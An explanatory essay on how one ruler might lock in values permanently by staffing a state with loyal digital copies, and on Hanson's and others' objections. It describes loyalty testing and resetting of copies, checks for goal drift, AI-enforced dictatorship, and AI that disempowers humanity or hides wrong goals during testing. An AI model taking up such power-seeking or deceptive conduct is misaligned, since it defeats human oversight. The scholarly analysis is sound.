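# Value lock-in through loyal digital copies of a single principal

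## What it would mean for one person's copies to fix values for good

Value lock-in through loyal digital copies is a hypothetical form of rule in which one person, or a small group acting as one, staffs a government with digital minds that share that person's goals. Software does not age, and a computer can copy it exactly, so if minds could run as software, they might keep governing by a ruler's goals long after the ruler's body had died.

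In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AI that imitated his personality very closely. Stalin could have lived on in that form and made enough copies to fill every seat in the Politburo (the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee) and every post in the police and the army. MacAskill concludes that such a regime could persist indefinitely if nobody outside it interfered.

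MacAskill claims that this might become possible but does not predict that anyone will do it. The person in Stalin's position is the principal, meaning the individual or unified group whose goals the copies serve. A loyal copy is a digital mind that pursues those goals and is copied either from the principal or from a single template built to serve the principal.

Many rulers have wanted their order to last forever, and none has managed it. MacAskill attributes this to the tools they had. Rulers died, could not determine their successors' values, and could not set up institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes afterwards. Even a handover to children or chosen allies changes a lot, as Holden Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century"*, and over a long enough period there are many handovers. The evidence conflicts on how much rulers' deaths have actually mattered.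 A living dictator also needs a coalition of supporters to run the state, and they can desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a dictator with loyal AI in the key posts would no longer need that coalition. In theory, the Stalin of the thought experiment escapes all these limits, because he does not die and his successors and officials are copies of him.

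### Three kinds of loyal copy

Much depends on whether the copies are uploads of the principal's mind or models trained to imitate him closely, and he might be better off using neither.

To make an emulation, engineers would scan a human brain and run a detailed model of it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. This model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none.

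Human emulation is a long way off. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but as of September 2025 no method could record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal.

Crude trained imitations already exist. *Who are you?* (2026) describes how builders make these "clones" or "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's interviews, public speech, writing or survey answers. The results so far are modest. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer a personality questionnaire as a particular individual would. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the population average or to the model's default expectations, and a low average error hid this. GPT-4, now an old model,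 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

A state with a lifetime of recordings and full control over training would start from a better position than a questionnaire study. But *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats some loss as inherent in every digital twin, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. This loss would be a particular problem for a regime meant to last. An imitation of Stalin would be most reliable on matters he left a record of, but a very old regime would spend most of its time on matters his record didn't cover.

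There is also some doubt about what the imitation should match. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a scoring method from Park and colleagues that divides the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. A twin gets full marks if it predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them. People change a little in two weeks, so any copy represents the principal at a particular date.

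The remaining option is an AI designed from the start to serve the principal, which need not resemble him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) focus mainly on this option in *AGI and Lock-in*, the fullest treatment of the subject. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The AI could spend a long time discussing with the principal how he would want his goals applied in edge cases. They expect this kind of AI to arrive before emulations and think it would allow finer control.

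Part of their reason is that a copied human brain has human wants. Some of these are agent-relative goals, which refer to whoever holds them, such as "my own comfort". Two identical Stalins who each want to be comfortable want different things, and may fight over them. Human values also change for reasons unrelated to the principal's purposes. A designed agent might avoid both problems, but only if its makers can give it the goals they intend, which is the unsolved alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a principal needs to solve only an easier version of it, since the agent's values have to be similar enough to his own, not identical. An emulation avoids much of the problem because it copies goals that already exist.

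### Saving, copying and resetting a mind

At any given moment, a digital mind consists of data and a program that runs it. In an emulation, the data would describe the modelled neurons and their connections. In a present-day language model, the data are the network's numerical weights and the text it is working on. An operator can store the data as a saved state and load it onto a thousand machines, creating a thousand minds that are identical until they receive different inputs. To undo these differences, the operator can reset a copy, which means deleting it and starting a new one from the saved state.

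Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a government could use copies of a saved emulation to staff a loyal state. Every copy starts with the same motives and loyalties, so the government could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software as they ran, and learn in advance how loyal the rest would be at the start. Once it found a state of the emulation it trusted, it could run billions of copies as a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps assigning one copy to watch each of the other residents. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before the old copy's opinions had time to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same routine for AI in a footnote, where a regime keeps replacing its workforce from a snapshot of a perfectly loyal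 model.

A reset also deletes whatever the copy has learned. A copy reset to the same memories every morning can check papers at a border but can hardly run a foreign policy. For long tasks, Shulman proposes letting a copy learn what it needs and then taking a new snapshot. The new snapshot keeps that learning, but it also keeps anything else that changed along the way, including what the copy wants.

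Finnveden and colleagues accept that a regime that constantly reset everything could not act competently. They suggest keeping the original mind in reserve as a judge. Experienced systems would do the daily work, and in hard cases the regime would start the saved mind afresh, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. Karnofsky imagines something more drastic, a virtual world whose inhabitants are all digital and which resets itself whenever any key feature changes.

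One person has already directed many copies of a single AI. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, one researcher and dozens of agents, all running the same internal model, did the work in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of code and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

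The case shows that one person can direct many copies of a model on a very large task, but it shows nothing about permanence, since the project lasted less than two weeks. The agents were also not copies of the researcher. Running the same model was not enough to make them an organisation. Martin and colleagues report that in early attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, until a platform built for the purpose kept a shared record of what remained to prove.

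### What counts as locking values in

In the Stalin story the ruler, the regime and the values all survive together, but one can survive without the others. An immortal dictator might outlive his original values if he reflected for a thousand years, changed his mind and gave up power. A state can keep its name and offices while the people in those offices come to want something else. Values can also outlive their authors. MacAskill notes that the liberal values the American founders wrote into the Constitution have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years.

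MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime, and that seems right for judging how the future goes. He counts any built-in procedure for revising values as part of those values. A principal whose one fixed goal was that officials obey the result of each election could lock in that goal, and policy could still change every few years.

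The standard definition, from Finnveden and colleagues, is based on probability. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. Value lock-in is the case in which the feature is what powerful actors care about. Before lock-in, they might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The probabilities are roughly those an observer would assign after watching the histories of millions of similar civilisations.

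The philosopher Toby Ord had used "lock-in" differently in *The Precipice* (2020). He was concerned with catastrophes that would destroy humanity's potential, including an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. For him, lock-in happens when key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". This is closer to ordinary speech, but it leaves unclear who must be unable to make the change. If Stalin's copies held every office, they could abolish the secret police in an afternoon, but they would not, because none of them would want to. To apply Ord's wording, one has to decide whether the copies count as able to change things. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem because they need to ask only how likely the change is. They concede that their definition puts a dictator's rash decision to freeze his current opinions in the same class as the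 settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

MacAskill thinks their definition of "lock-in" is the best available but still prefers to avoid the word. It suggests a trap that nobody can leave, but he worries most about cases in which the people in charge could leave and choose not to. Defining it as any persistent state of society does not help much either. A loose version would include a decent society that stayed decent for thousands of years, and a strict one would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

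His own term is persistent path-dependence. An event has this property if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if those effects change how good we should expect the future to be. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, he adds that "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting, and that he uses it only as shorthand for a large amount of path-dependence. The two terms differ mostly in degree. For the narrower case of a principal and loyal copies, "value lock-in" is clear enough as long as it is used with the probabilistic meaning.

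Definitions of lock-in differ on how long it must last. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, applies the word to anything stable for centuries or more, while Karnofsky means "plausibly for billions of years". Finnveden and colleagues reserve "permanent" for lock-in that lasts until the civilisation itself ends. They also count lock-in that ends earlier if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is. Their example is a regime that holds for a billion years and then meets aliens.

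A million years is about three times the age of our species. A regime that aimed to last millions of years could stay on Earth and forbid new technology and new ideas, so that its officials rarely met a situation the principal had not foreseen. But to last billions of years, it would have to leave before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable, which would require its copies to keep learning.

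## The argument that such a regime could last indefinitely

The idea of a government made of loyal copies predates most writing on lock-in. Shulman set it out in a 2010 paper on how evolution would act on emulations once people could copy them cheaply. He concluded that evolution would favour groups whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for one another's aims, and that such a group could run a state with "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". Later writers extended the argument from emulations to AI and suggested that such a state could last for anywhere from millions of years to forever.

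### Why Shulman expected such groups to win

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism, by analogy with social insects, if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for aims they all share. Sacrifice here mostly means accepting deletion, and many of the group's advantages come from being able to delete its members freely.

One advantage is in ordinary work. People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, bored and distracted, and need sleep. An operator could regularly save an emulation's state and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that moment, have it do the task, and then delete it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement.

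He expects even more from experiments on training. The group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one member by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The group could reuse the computers that had run the failed copies.

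In an unregulated market, even a modest advantage could be decisive. People would keep making copies for as long as an emulation earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall until they barely covered the hardware. A more productive lineage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insisted on their own survival could no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their improvements. A company that developed a better worker would have to stop its customers from pirating it, and they would be very tempted because labour is such a large part of business costs. Copies that shared the superorganism's aims would avoid reproducing too much even without a law against it.

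A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that a ban would hold. He assumes that an emulation economy might double within weeks, and at that speed a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that didn't. He also gives an example in which either of two powers could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants want to live, attacking means a 90 percent chance of death for each of them. A superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletions and replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware from the spoils.

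The proposal depends on finding minds that accept deletion. Shulman points to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity as such. Someone with this view might think that being deleted and replaced by last night's copy was no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. But that question was about a successor who carries on from the original, and Shulman acknowledges that a copy started from an earlier state is more like a sibling. Some minds might accept deletion for other reasons. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies carried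 on her projects. The proposal could work even if this attitude were rare, because an operator could choose whom to scan.

This argument predicts which kind of group would win, but the winners might not share the principal's goals, because competition rewards productive lineages and the principal's copies may not be among them. Shulman also notes that competition would put pressure on values. If an alteration raises output but risks causing insanity or changing goals, a lineage that refuses it may fall behind and lose the means to run at all, so the alteration spreads. Over time, he warns, this could produce a population that earlier generations would have considered worthless. The pressure would continue until a global authority was strong enough to control it, and Shulman thinks emulations would probably try to create one if they could.

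Two states that distrust each other could begin with a treaty. They could staff joint inspection teams with copies from both sides and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so that the inspectors could not use what they learned to help plan an attack. The same arrangement on a larger scale could bring many superorganisms under one government.

Shulman's method works the same way whatever the copies believe. He says a state staffed this way could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal democratic constitution, or could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Copies of a conscientious judge would be as uniform as copies of Stalin, so the argument that lock-in is feasible applies to good regimes as well as terrible ones.

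### The four premises

Shulman described his paper as a very brief sketch. More than a decade later, in *AGI and Lock-in*, he, Finnveden and Riedel argued for a more general claim. They replaced emulations with institutions run by AGI, and the values to be preserved could be almost anything, including the wishes of one principal. Their argument needs four things to be true:

- Storage: a detailed record of the principal's values, possibly a whole mind, can survive without damage for as long as the regime needs it.
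- Alignment: engineers can build agents that understand those values and pursue them.
- Drift: the regime can stop its agents' goals from changing as they learn and as newer systems take over from them.
- Defence: the regime can hold off natural disasters, rebels and rival powers.

In MacAskill's practical version of the argument, a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution trains an AGI to understand it, with the goal of enforcing it. The power then gives the AGI control of the country, or at least builds every military and police system to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It also stores the AGI's weights in several places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the systems now in charge still have the goals they started with. For a single principal, the constitution could be as simple as an instruction to do what he would have wanted.

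MacAskill starts with a power that has already beaten its rivals, so he assumes much of the defence premise. He also considers a world without a single dominant power. A country could lock in its values within its own borders, and those values would last if it later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Countries could also sign treaties that AI systems enforced on both sides, although each side would need a way to verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that such agreements could be set up to continue even if both parties came to regret them.

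How the regime would fail depends on which premise is false. If storage failed, the current copies might still be loyal, but the regime would have lost the original needed to check them, and small errors could accumulate unnoticed. If defence failed, the principal's values could survive intact in an archive but have no influence. If the copies' values drifted, the regime might survive with different goals.

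A failure of alignment could be worse, because the other three premises might still hold. The regime would then lock in goals that the principal never had. MacAskill similarly argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so its values would shape the long-run future in place of ours.

Finnveden and colleagues regard storage and defence as solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They consider a regime that lasts for millions of years on Earth the most likely to be feasible. They still see a chance of 20 percent or more that a regime could last a trillion years, about 70 times the present age of the universe.

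If the four premises were independent and equally likely to be true, each would need a probability of about 67 percent for all four to have a 20 percent chance of being true together. But the premises are connected. A reliable way to read an agent's goals from its internal workings would help with both alignment and drift, so multiplying four separate guesses would probably give too low a number.

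These are all estimates of feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could make itself stable for a very long time if it invested enough in this. They do not claim that such an institution will exist, or that its leaders would want such stability. Someone could accept all four premises and still think the outcome very unlikely, because they expect that no one will ever hold that much power or that those who do will prefer to keep their options open.

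### Why close enough might do

Alignment is one of the two weaker premises, so it matters how well the principal has to solve it. Finnveden and colleagues think the agents' values only need to be similar to his, which is easier to achieve, and their definition of value lock-in allows for that. If the agents end up with goals very close to Stalin's and never change them, the values are locked in, even if Stalin would have objected to some of them.

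The principal would also have advantages over a company that builds AI today. With no rivals left, he would not have to release a system before a competitor did, and he could accept one that was slow or expensive to run if it was easier to check. He could spend decades testing it and, for as long as he lived, correct its mistakes about what he wanted. If designed agents still proved unreliable and brain scanning had become possible, he could use emulations instead.

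MacAskill thinks that futures directed by different groups of humans, all equally easy to imagine today, probably differ enormously in value. If he is right, even a small error in the goals of agents that are "similar enough" to the principal could eventually produce a world he would have hated. He might accept an AI that ran a city slightly differently from how he would have, but the same error would matter more in an AI that was going to settle a galaxy. Solving the easier version of the problem is enough for stability, but a principal who cares about the details might want more. Even that version remains hard, because an agent with the wrong goals might behave well throughout testing.

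A principal who chose emulation might reduce drift by editing himself. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and that this will be easiest for digital people, whose minds are already data. A religious zealot could make himself so certain that no evidence would change his mind. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as the wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep having that wish. A principal could edit himself this way once and then copy the result. He would need to be sure the change was right, since the edited version would not want to undo it.

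The same technology could make such a regime easier to defend. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. He thinks the population of a permanent dictatorship would be much more likely to support the regime than to secretly hate it, because the regime would have designed them to support it. Such a regime might need few police.

### Buying stability in stages

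Finnveden and colleagues argue that a new ruler could start without everything he needs to make his regime last indefinitely. A regime that is secure for a few decades can spend them researching how to stay secure for a few centuries, and then use the centuries in the same way. It would need some loyal systems and a firm hold on power at the start, but it could develop the most durable storage and the most reliable checks on its agents later.

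MacAskill calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can make it very probable that they will stay in power for 10 years. During that time they find a way to make the next 20 years equally secure, and during those 20 years they secure the next 40. He takes the name from "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds to people's life expectancy faster than they age. People who reached it could live indefinitely even though no one had yet invented a treatment for living forever.

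In a footnote, MacAskill gives the mathematics. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, meaning the risk per year that the regime ends at time t if it has lasted until then. The probability that it survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral of its hazard rate over all future time is finite, which requires the rate to fall faster than 1/t. If the rate is constant, the regime is very unlikely to survive for long periods. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling in each century would have about 2 chances in 10^44 of lasting a million years.

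The example of stages lasting 10, 20 and 40 years is a borderline case. If the leaders have a 5 percent chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before, their hazard rate falls roughly in line with 1/t. That is just too slow, so they are certain to lose power eventually, but they would still have about a 42 percent chance of lasting a million years, a 25 percent chance of lasting a billion and a 15 percent chance of lasting a trillion. If the risk also halved from one stage to the next, starting at 5 percent, they would have about a 90 percent chance of never losing power.

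The regime doesn't need to be perfect at any point, but its risks have to keep shrinking. Any danger it cannot reduce keeps its yearly risk of ending from falling below a certain level. If a disaster that would end the regime always had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the regime would have at best a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. This helps explain why Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about millions of years than about a trillion.

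MacAskill thinks the process may already be possible. The point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists, since a group needs only enough of a head start to still be in charge when it arrives. He suggests the American founders might turn out to be an example. If the United States builds superintelligence first, and the world that follows has AI-enforced institutions based on the liberal values in the US Constitution, the founders will have steered the long-run future from the eighteenth century.

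Control could also become more thorough over time. A group might at first secure only its own position and later start fixing particular laws, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually led to many more. In the early stages, though, the people in charge would be ordinary humans, with no saved state to return to. Their views could change a great deal before they were able to preserve them, and they would then lock in whatever they wanted by that point. The founders' liberal values have changed over 250 years. Staged investment can explain how a group might keep power until permanent rule becomes possible, but it gives less reason to think that the group's original values would last that long.

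### From feasible to likely

MacAskill goes further than Finnveden and colleagues, because he thinks events with extremely persistent effects are reasonably likely within our lifetimes. He argues that although nothing so far has stayed fixed for long, this does not show that upheaval will continue if its main causes are about to disappear. He gives the example of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. New technology, for instance, has often upset established powers, but it would stop doing so once a civilisation had invented everything it ever would.

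Most of his argument that this is likely concerns motives. He expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves faster and faster, to turn one country or alliance's small lead into overwhelming power. It would also bring new weapons and persuasive new ideologies, giving leaders urgent reasons to tighten control, at least for a while. If they could live indefinitely, self-interest alone would be enough to make them want to keep that control. Once they had secured 10 years, it is hard to see why they would turn down another 20. Even people with decent values might think it reckless to leave the future open, since fascists could take over later.

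Many people in history have tried to lock in their values. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. This is convincing evidence of motive, but it also shows how quickly one ruler could undo another's settlement, which fits MacAskill's view that past rulers wanted to lock in values but lacked the means.

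MacAskill accepts that a global dictator with the means to stay in power indefinitely might still give it up or reflect at length on his values, so a dictatorship would not settle the future by itself. But he thinks serious reflection would be less likely, because a dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

MacAskill's overall estimate is that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes, which now range from wonderful to terrible, spread around their average. The estimate differs from a one-in-three chance of lock-in because it is consistent with more than one scenario. There could be a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, or the century could be certain to settle a third of what is now open.

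He offers the number as his own view and does not derive it. It depends partly on how soon AGI might arrive. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus was a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045, under one definition of AGI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. He also says there that he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will happen.

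The estimate also covers much more than loyal copies. Part of the reduction comes from the risks of human extinction and loss of control to AI, but MacAskill attributes most of it to other causes, including AI-enforced constitutions, space settlement, and ordinary people who live for a very long time and never change their minds. Rule by one principal's copies would account for only some of what remains, and he does not estimate how much.

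## The argument that its values would change anyway

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has disputed the case for permanent rule by copies since soon after Shulman first made it. His book *The Age of Em* forecasts an economy run by emulations, so he accepts that minds could run as software and that people would copy them in huge numbers, but he doubts that the copies would keep wanting the same things. Other sceptics reach similar conclusions from history and the study of culture. Their main objection, which leaves the storage premise largely aside, is that the regime has to put a stored mind to work, and that working in a changing world will change it.

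### Whether values are a separate part of a mind

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson suggested that Shulman was assuming that a mind's values fit into a small file that never changes. Working out how to satisfy those values may take enormous effort, but storing them takes almost none. If so, there is no obvious reason why a thousand government departments would find it harder to use one shared file than a thousand different ones.

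Hanson thinks a large mind may have no such file. Its values may be mixed in with everything else it knows and does, so parts of a system that adapt to different local conditions may develop different values. A regime would have to find and remove these differences, which Hanson expects would take a lot of resources. Suppose a copy of Stalin has run a port for five years and learned which smugglers to arrest and which to use as informers. An inspector who compared him with the saved state would find many differences, nearly all of them things he needed to learn. The inspector would have to decide whether the copy's new tolerance of some smugglers was a skill or a change in his values.

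Hanson also argues that the parts of one brain share aims more fully than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a firm more fully than the citizens of a nation. He grants that loyal groups might become somewhat larger, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation. Extra loyalty would probably have drawbacks, too. Human minds have already evolved over a long time to suit loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

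The pattern is weak evidence about copies, because no nation has ever had citizens who all began as the same person. The point about detection is harder to answer, because copies that start out identical still diverge once they have different jobs, and MacAskill's periodic checks against the stored original are useful only if they can detect this. A better reply, from a commenter under Hanson's post, is that the copies need to share only obedience to a particular chain of command and could differ about everything else. That would leave much less to check in most of them. But the copies at the top of the chain would still need the principal's goals in full, and they would have the most complicated jobs and the most to learn.

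### Whether a government needs shared values at all

Shulman expected groups with shared values to win because they could coordinate so well. Hanson replies that people already get most of these benefits easily from property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers who used their land badly went hungry and lost out to better farmers, and nobody had to be devoted to a common cause. Before its operator started it, an emulation could agree to receive certain resources and accept that its life would end when it could no longer pay to run. Competition would favour minds that accepted such terms peacefully, but this is a much milder requirement than devotion to a superorganism. An emulation economy would need property law anyway, to stop copies of one person from robbing or enslaving copies of another. Applying the same law among copies of a single person would take little extra effort.

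Hanson adds that even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination. The early trouble in Anthropic's Fermat project, where every agent ran the same model, is consistent with his point.

This is a good answer to Shulman's prediction that competition would produce superorganisms, but it has less force against a ruler who wants loyal copies for his own reasons. He wants officials who will pursue his goals after he is dead, and a contract cannot keep the copies loyal if they are also the police and judges who would have to enforce it. The later version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is also less exposed to Hanson's objection, because it starts with an institution that already has uncontested power and could run its economy less efficiently than a market would without losing that power.

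### What short-lived copies would fail to learn

Hanson objects that if a regime kept resetting its copies, as Shulman proposed, it would innovate much less. Copies that do different tasks adapt differently, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The regime could keep the copy that did best on average across all tasks, but that copy might be much worse at each task than a specialist.

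Replacing copies regularly can greatly reduce the useful work they do. Suppose a regime deletes every copy after 12 months because it does not trust older ones. Each new copy is made from a template that knows nothing about reactor design, and it needs six months to reach the frontier of the field, so it spends half its life learning. A rival state lets its specialists keep what they learn. Over ten years, the regime gets 60 months of useful work from one position in its design office, while the rival gets 114. The regime could make up the difference with about twice as many computers.

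If the field grows, more computers may not be enough. Suppose a beginner needs six months of study in the first year, seven in the second, and one more each year after that. The rival's specialist spends one month of each later year catching up and works for the other eleven. After seven years, the rival's desk has had 72 months of useful work and the regime's has had 21. In the seventh year, even if the regime runs a thousand copies, each one studies for all 12 months and is deleted just as it is ready to begin work.

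If learning a field takes time L and each copy lasts for time T, the useful share of a copy's life is 1 − L/T. If L is as long as T, no copy gets any work done. The regime could divide the field into narrower specialities, though some problems need one mind that understands all of it. It could also let copies live longer, but it kept their lives short because older copies might drift.

Shulman's remedy for long tasks is to let a copy learn and then take a new snapshot, which removes most of this burden. The regime would need to put a copy through the first six months of study only once. It would then have a separate template for each field, each with its own history since it split from the original. Human specialists work together without merging their minds, so the lack of merging is not fatal to innovation.

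The regime could keep most of its ability to innovate, but it would lose the advantage of a single trusted template. With a thousand fields, it would have a thousand templates to check, which brings back Hanson's point about how hard it is to detect divergence.

Developers of a designed AI could also train the next version on records of what all the copies did. This would be a kind of merging, though the training might alter goals as well as skills. A ruler with no rivals can also tolerate slow innovation. It matters most while the regime is still competing for power, or if the regime later faces a danger it can't survive without new knowledge.

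### Why living forever would not be enough

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) relied heavily on the fact that software need not die. Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality achieves much less than MacAskill thinks. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet it changes and decays. Immortality doesn't bring power either. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria constantly compete with one another.

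Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could put one power in charge of everything is "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it soon outmatches all of humanity. He considers this unlikely. He also expects that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues can accept this last point because their definition of lock-in already allows for it. MacAskill's 2025 essay describes other routes to such control, including treaties enforced by AI and power secured in stages. But it still relies heavily on an intelligence explosion, so readers who share Hanson's doubts about sudden leaps in AI will not find it fully convincing.

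Unlike a firm or a city, a regime of loyal copies could restart its founder every day. A city's inhabitants die and are replaced by people who grew up in different conditions, and a firm's founder can't be restarted. Software is a closer comparison. A program left untouched since 1998 hasn't changed, but it may not run on any current machine, and the old programs people still use are mostly ones that programmers kept changing. The regime would face a similar choice between preserving its copies unchanged and modifying them to keep them useful.

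### How adaptation makes a system rot

Hanson theorizes that as systems adapt, they become fragile and harder to adapt again. In *Why Does Software Rot?* (2016), he divides a system into content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. As people fit more content to an architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change because the content depends on it.

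In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how this happens in practice. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers, usually haphazardly, which makes parts that used to be separate depend on each other. Each new dependency makes the next change harder, so people make fewer and fewer changes. For example, a regime might identify its subjects by their fingerprints, and its tax, ration and prison systems might all come to depend on the fingerprint register. Once most of its subjects were digital and had no fingers, officials would have to rebuild all of these systems together.

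Programmers can refactor a program, reorganising its structure without changing what it does. Hanson thinks this only delays the program's decay, and he still held that view in a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. He sees similar decay in law, firms and empires, and cites Justinian's simplification of Roman law as an example of refactoring. Biospheres and competitive industries seem to keep renewing themselves even though the organisms and firms in them decay. Hanson asks whether a world government would renew itself like a biosphere or decay like an organism, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay, but leaves both questions open. A government staffed by copies of one mind looks more like a single organism than a biosphere.

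Hanson's argument implies that heavily modified programs should age faster than programs people leave alone. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire says he believes the reverse. His example is Linux, which Linus Torvalds wrote to run on one kind of PC. By 2015, more than 14,000 programmers had contributed to over 20 million lines of code, and Linux ran much of the internet. Lemire credits modularity, which lets someone repair the sound without touching anything else, along with testing and other tools. He expects older AIs to be better at most things than younger ones.

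Hanson answers that such programs last because their core architecture suits a problem that has stayed much the same, and that people start again when the problem changes enough. Neither of them offers measurements in this exchange, so the answer depends on whose examples seem typical. Digital minds may also differ from programs that people write by hand. One commenter argued that neural networks can learn new tasks by building on old ones and so need not rot. Hanson replied that networks still have some architecture and had not yet dealt with systems of the relevant complexity.

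Even if Lemire is right, the principal has a problem. In the comments under his post, Lemire compares a constantly updated AI to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. The AI would keep growing and learning until none of its original code was left. Linux has thrived because thousands of people made it do things that Torvalds had not planned. A principal who wants to preserve his goals would not want them to change in that way.

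Rot makes a regime less flexible, but a rigid regime may hold its values very firmly. Rot changes those values only if the regime fails and someone with other goals builds its successor. In a market, a competitor often does this. A dominant regime could have loyal copies build the successor. It could also replace minds that had become too inflexible. Hanson guessed in *The Age of Em* that emulations would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and that fresh scans of young people would replace them. A regime of Stalin copies could go back to the original scan of Stalin.

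Hanson thinks designers have halted decay only in small systems, in stable conditions or with extraordinary effort. A government with billions of workers and no rivals might manage that effort. But each time it rebuilt itself, it would risk getting its goals wrong.

### Forces that nobody controls

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objects on broader grounds. He argues that civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values, and he would not be surprised if that continued, even with AIs that shared our values at first. Aligning one generation of AIs would not guarantee that every later generation stayed aligned, because cultural and evolutionary forces could still change values greatly. Barnett accepts that AGI makes some forms of lock-in more likely, but he is sceptical of the radical forms, in which a group never changes, dies or rots.

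Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, makes a similar point with examples from history. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and stricter hierarchies should spread. He argues that no generation really chooses the future while there is strong competition or a lot of random drift. He thinks technology and economics played a larger role than drift. He estimates that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC. Values changed when people took up farming, but to a significant degree they changed in response to the new way of life.

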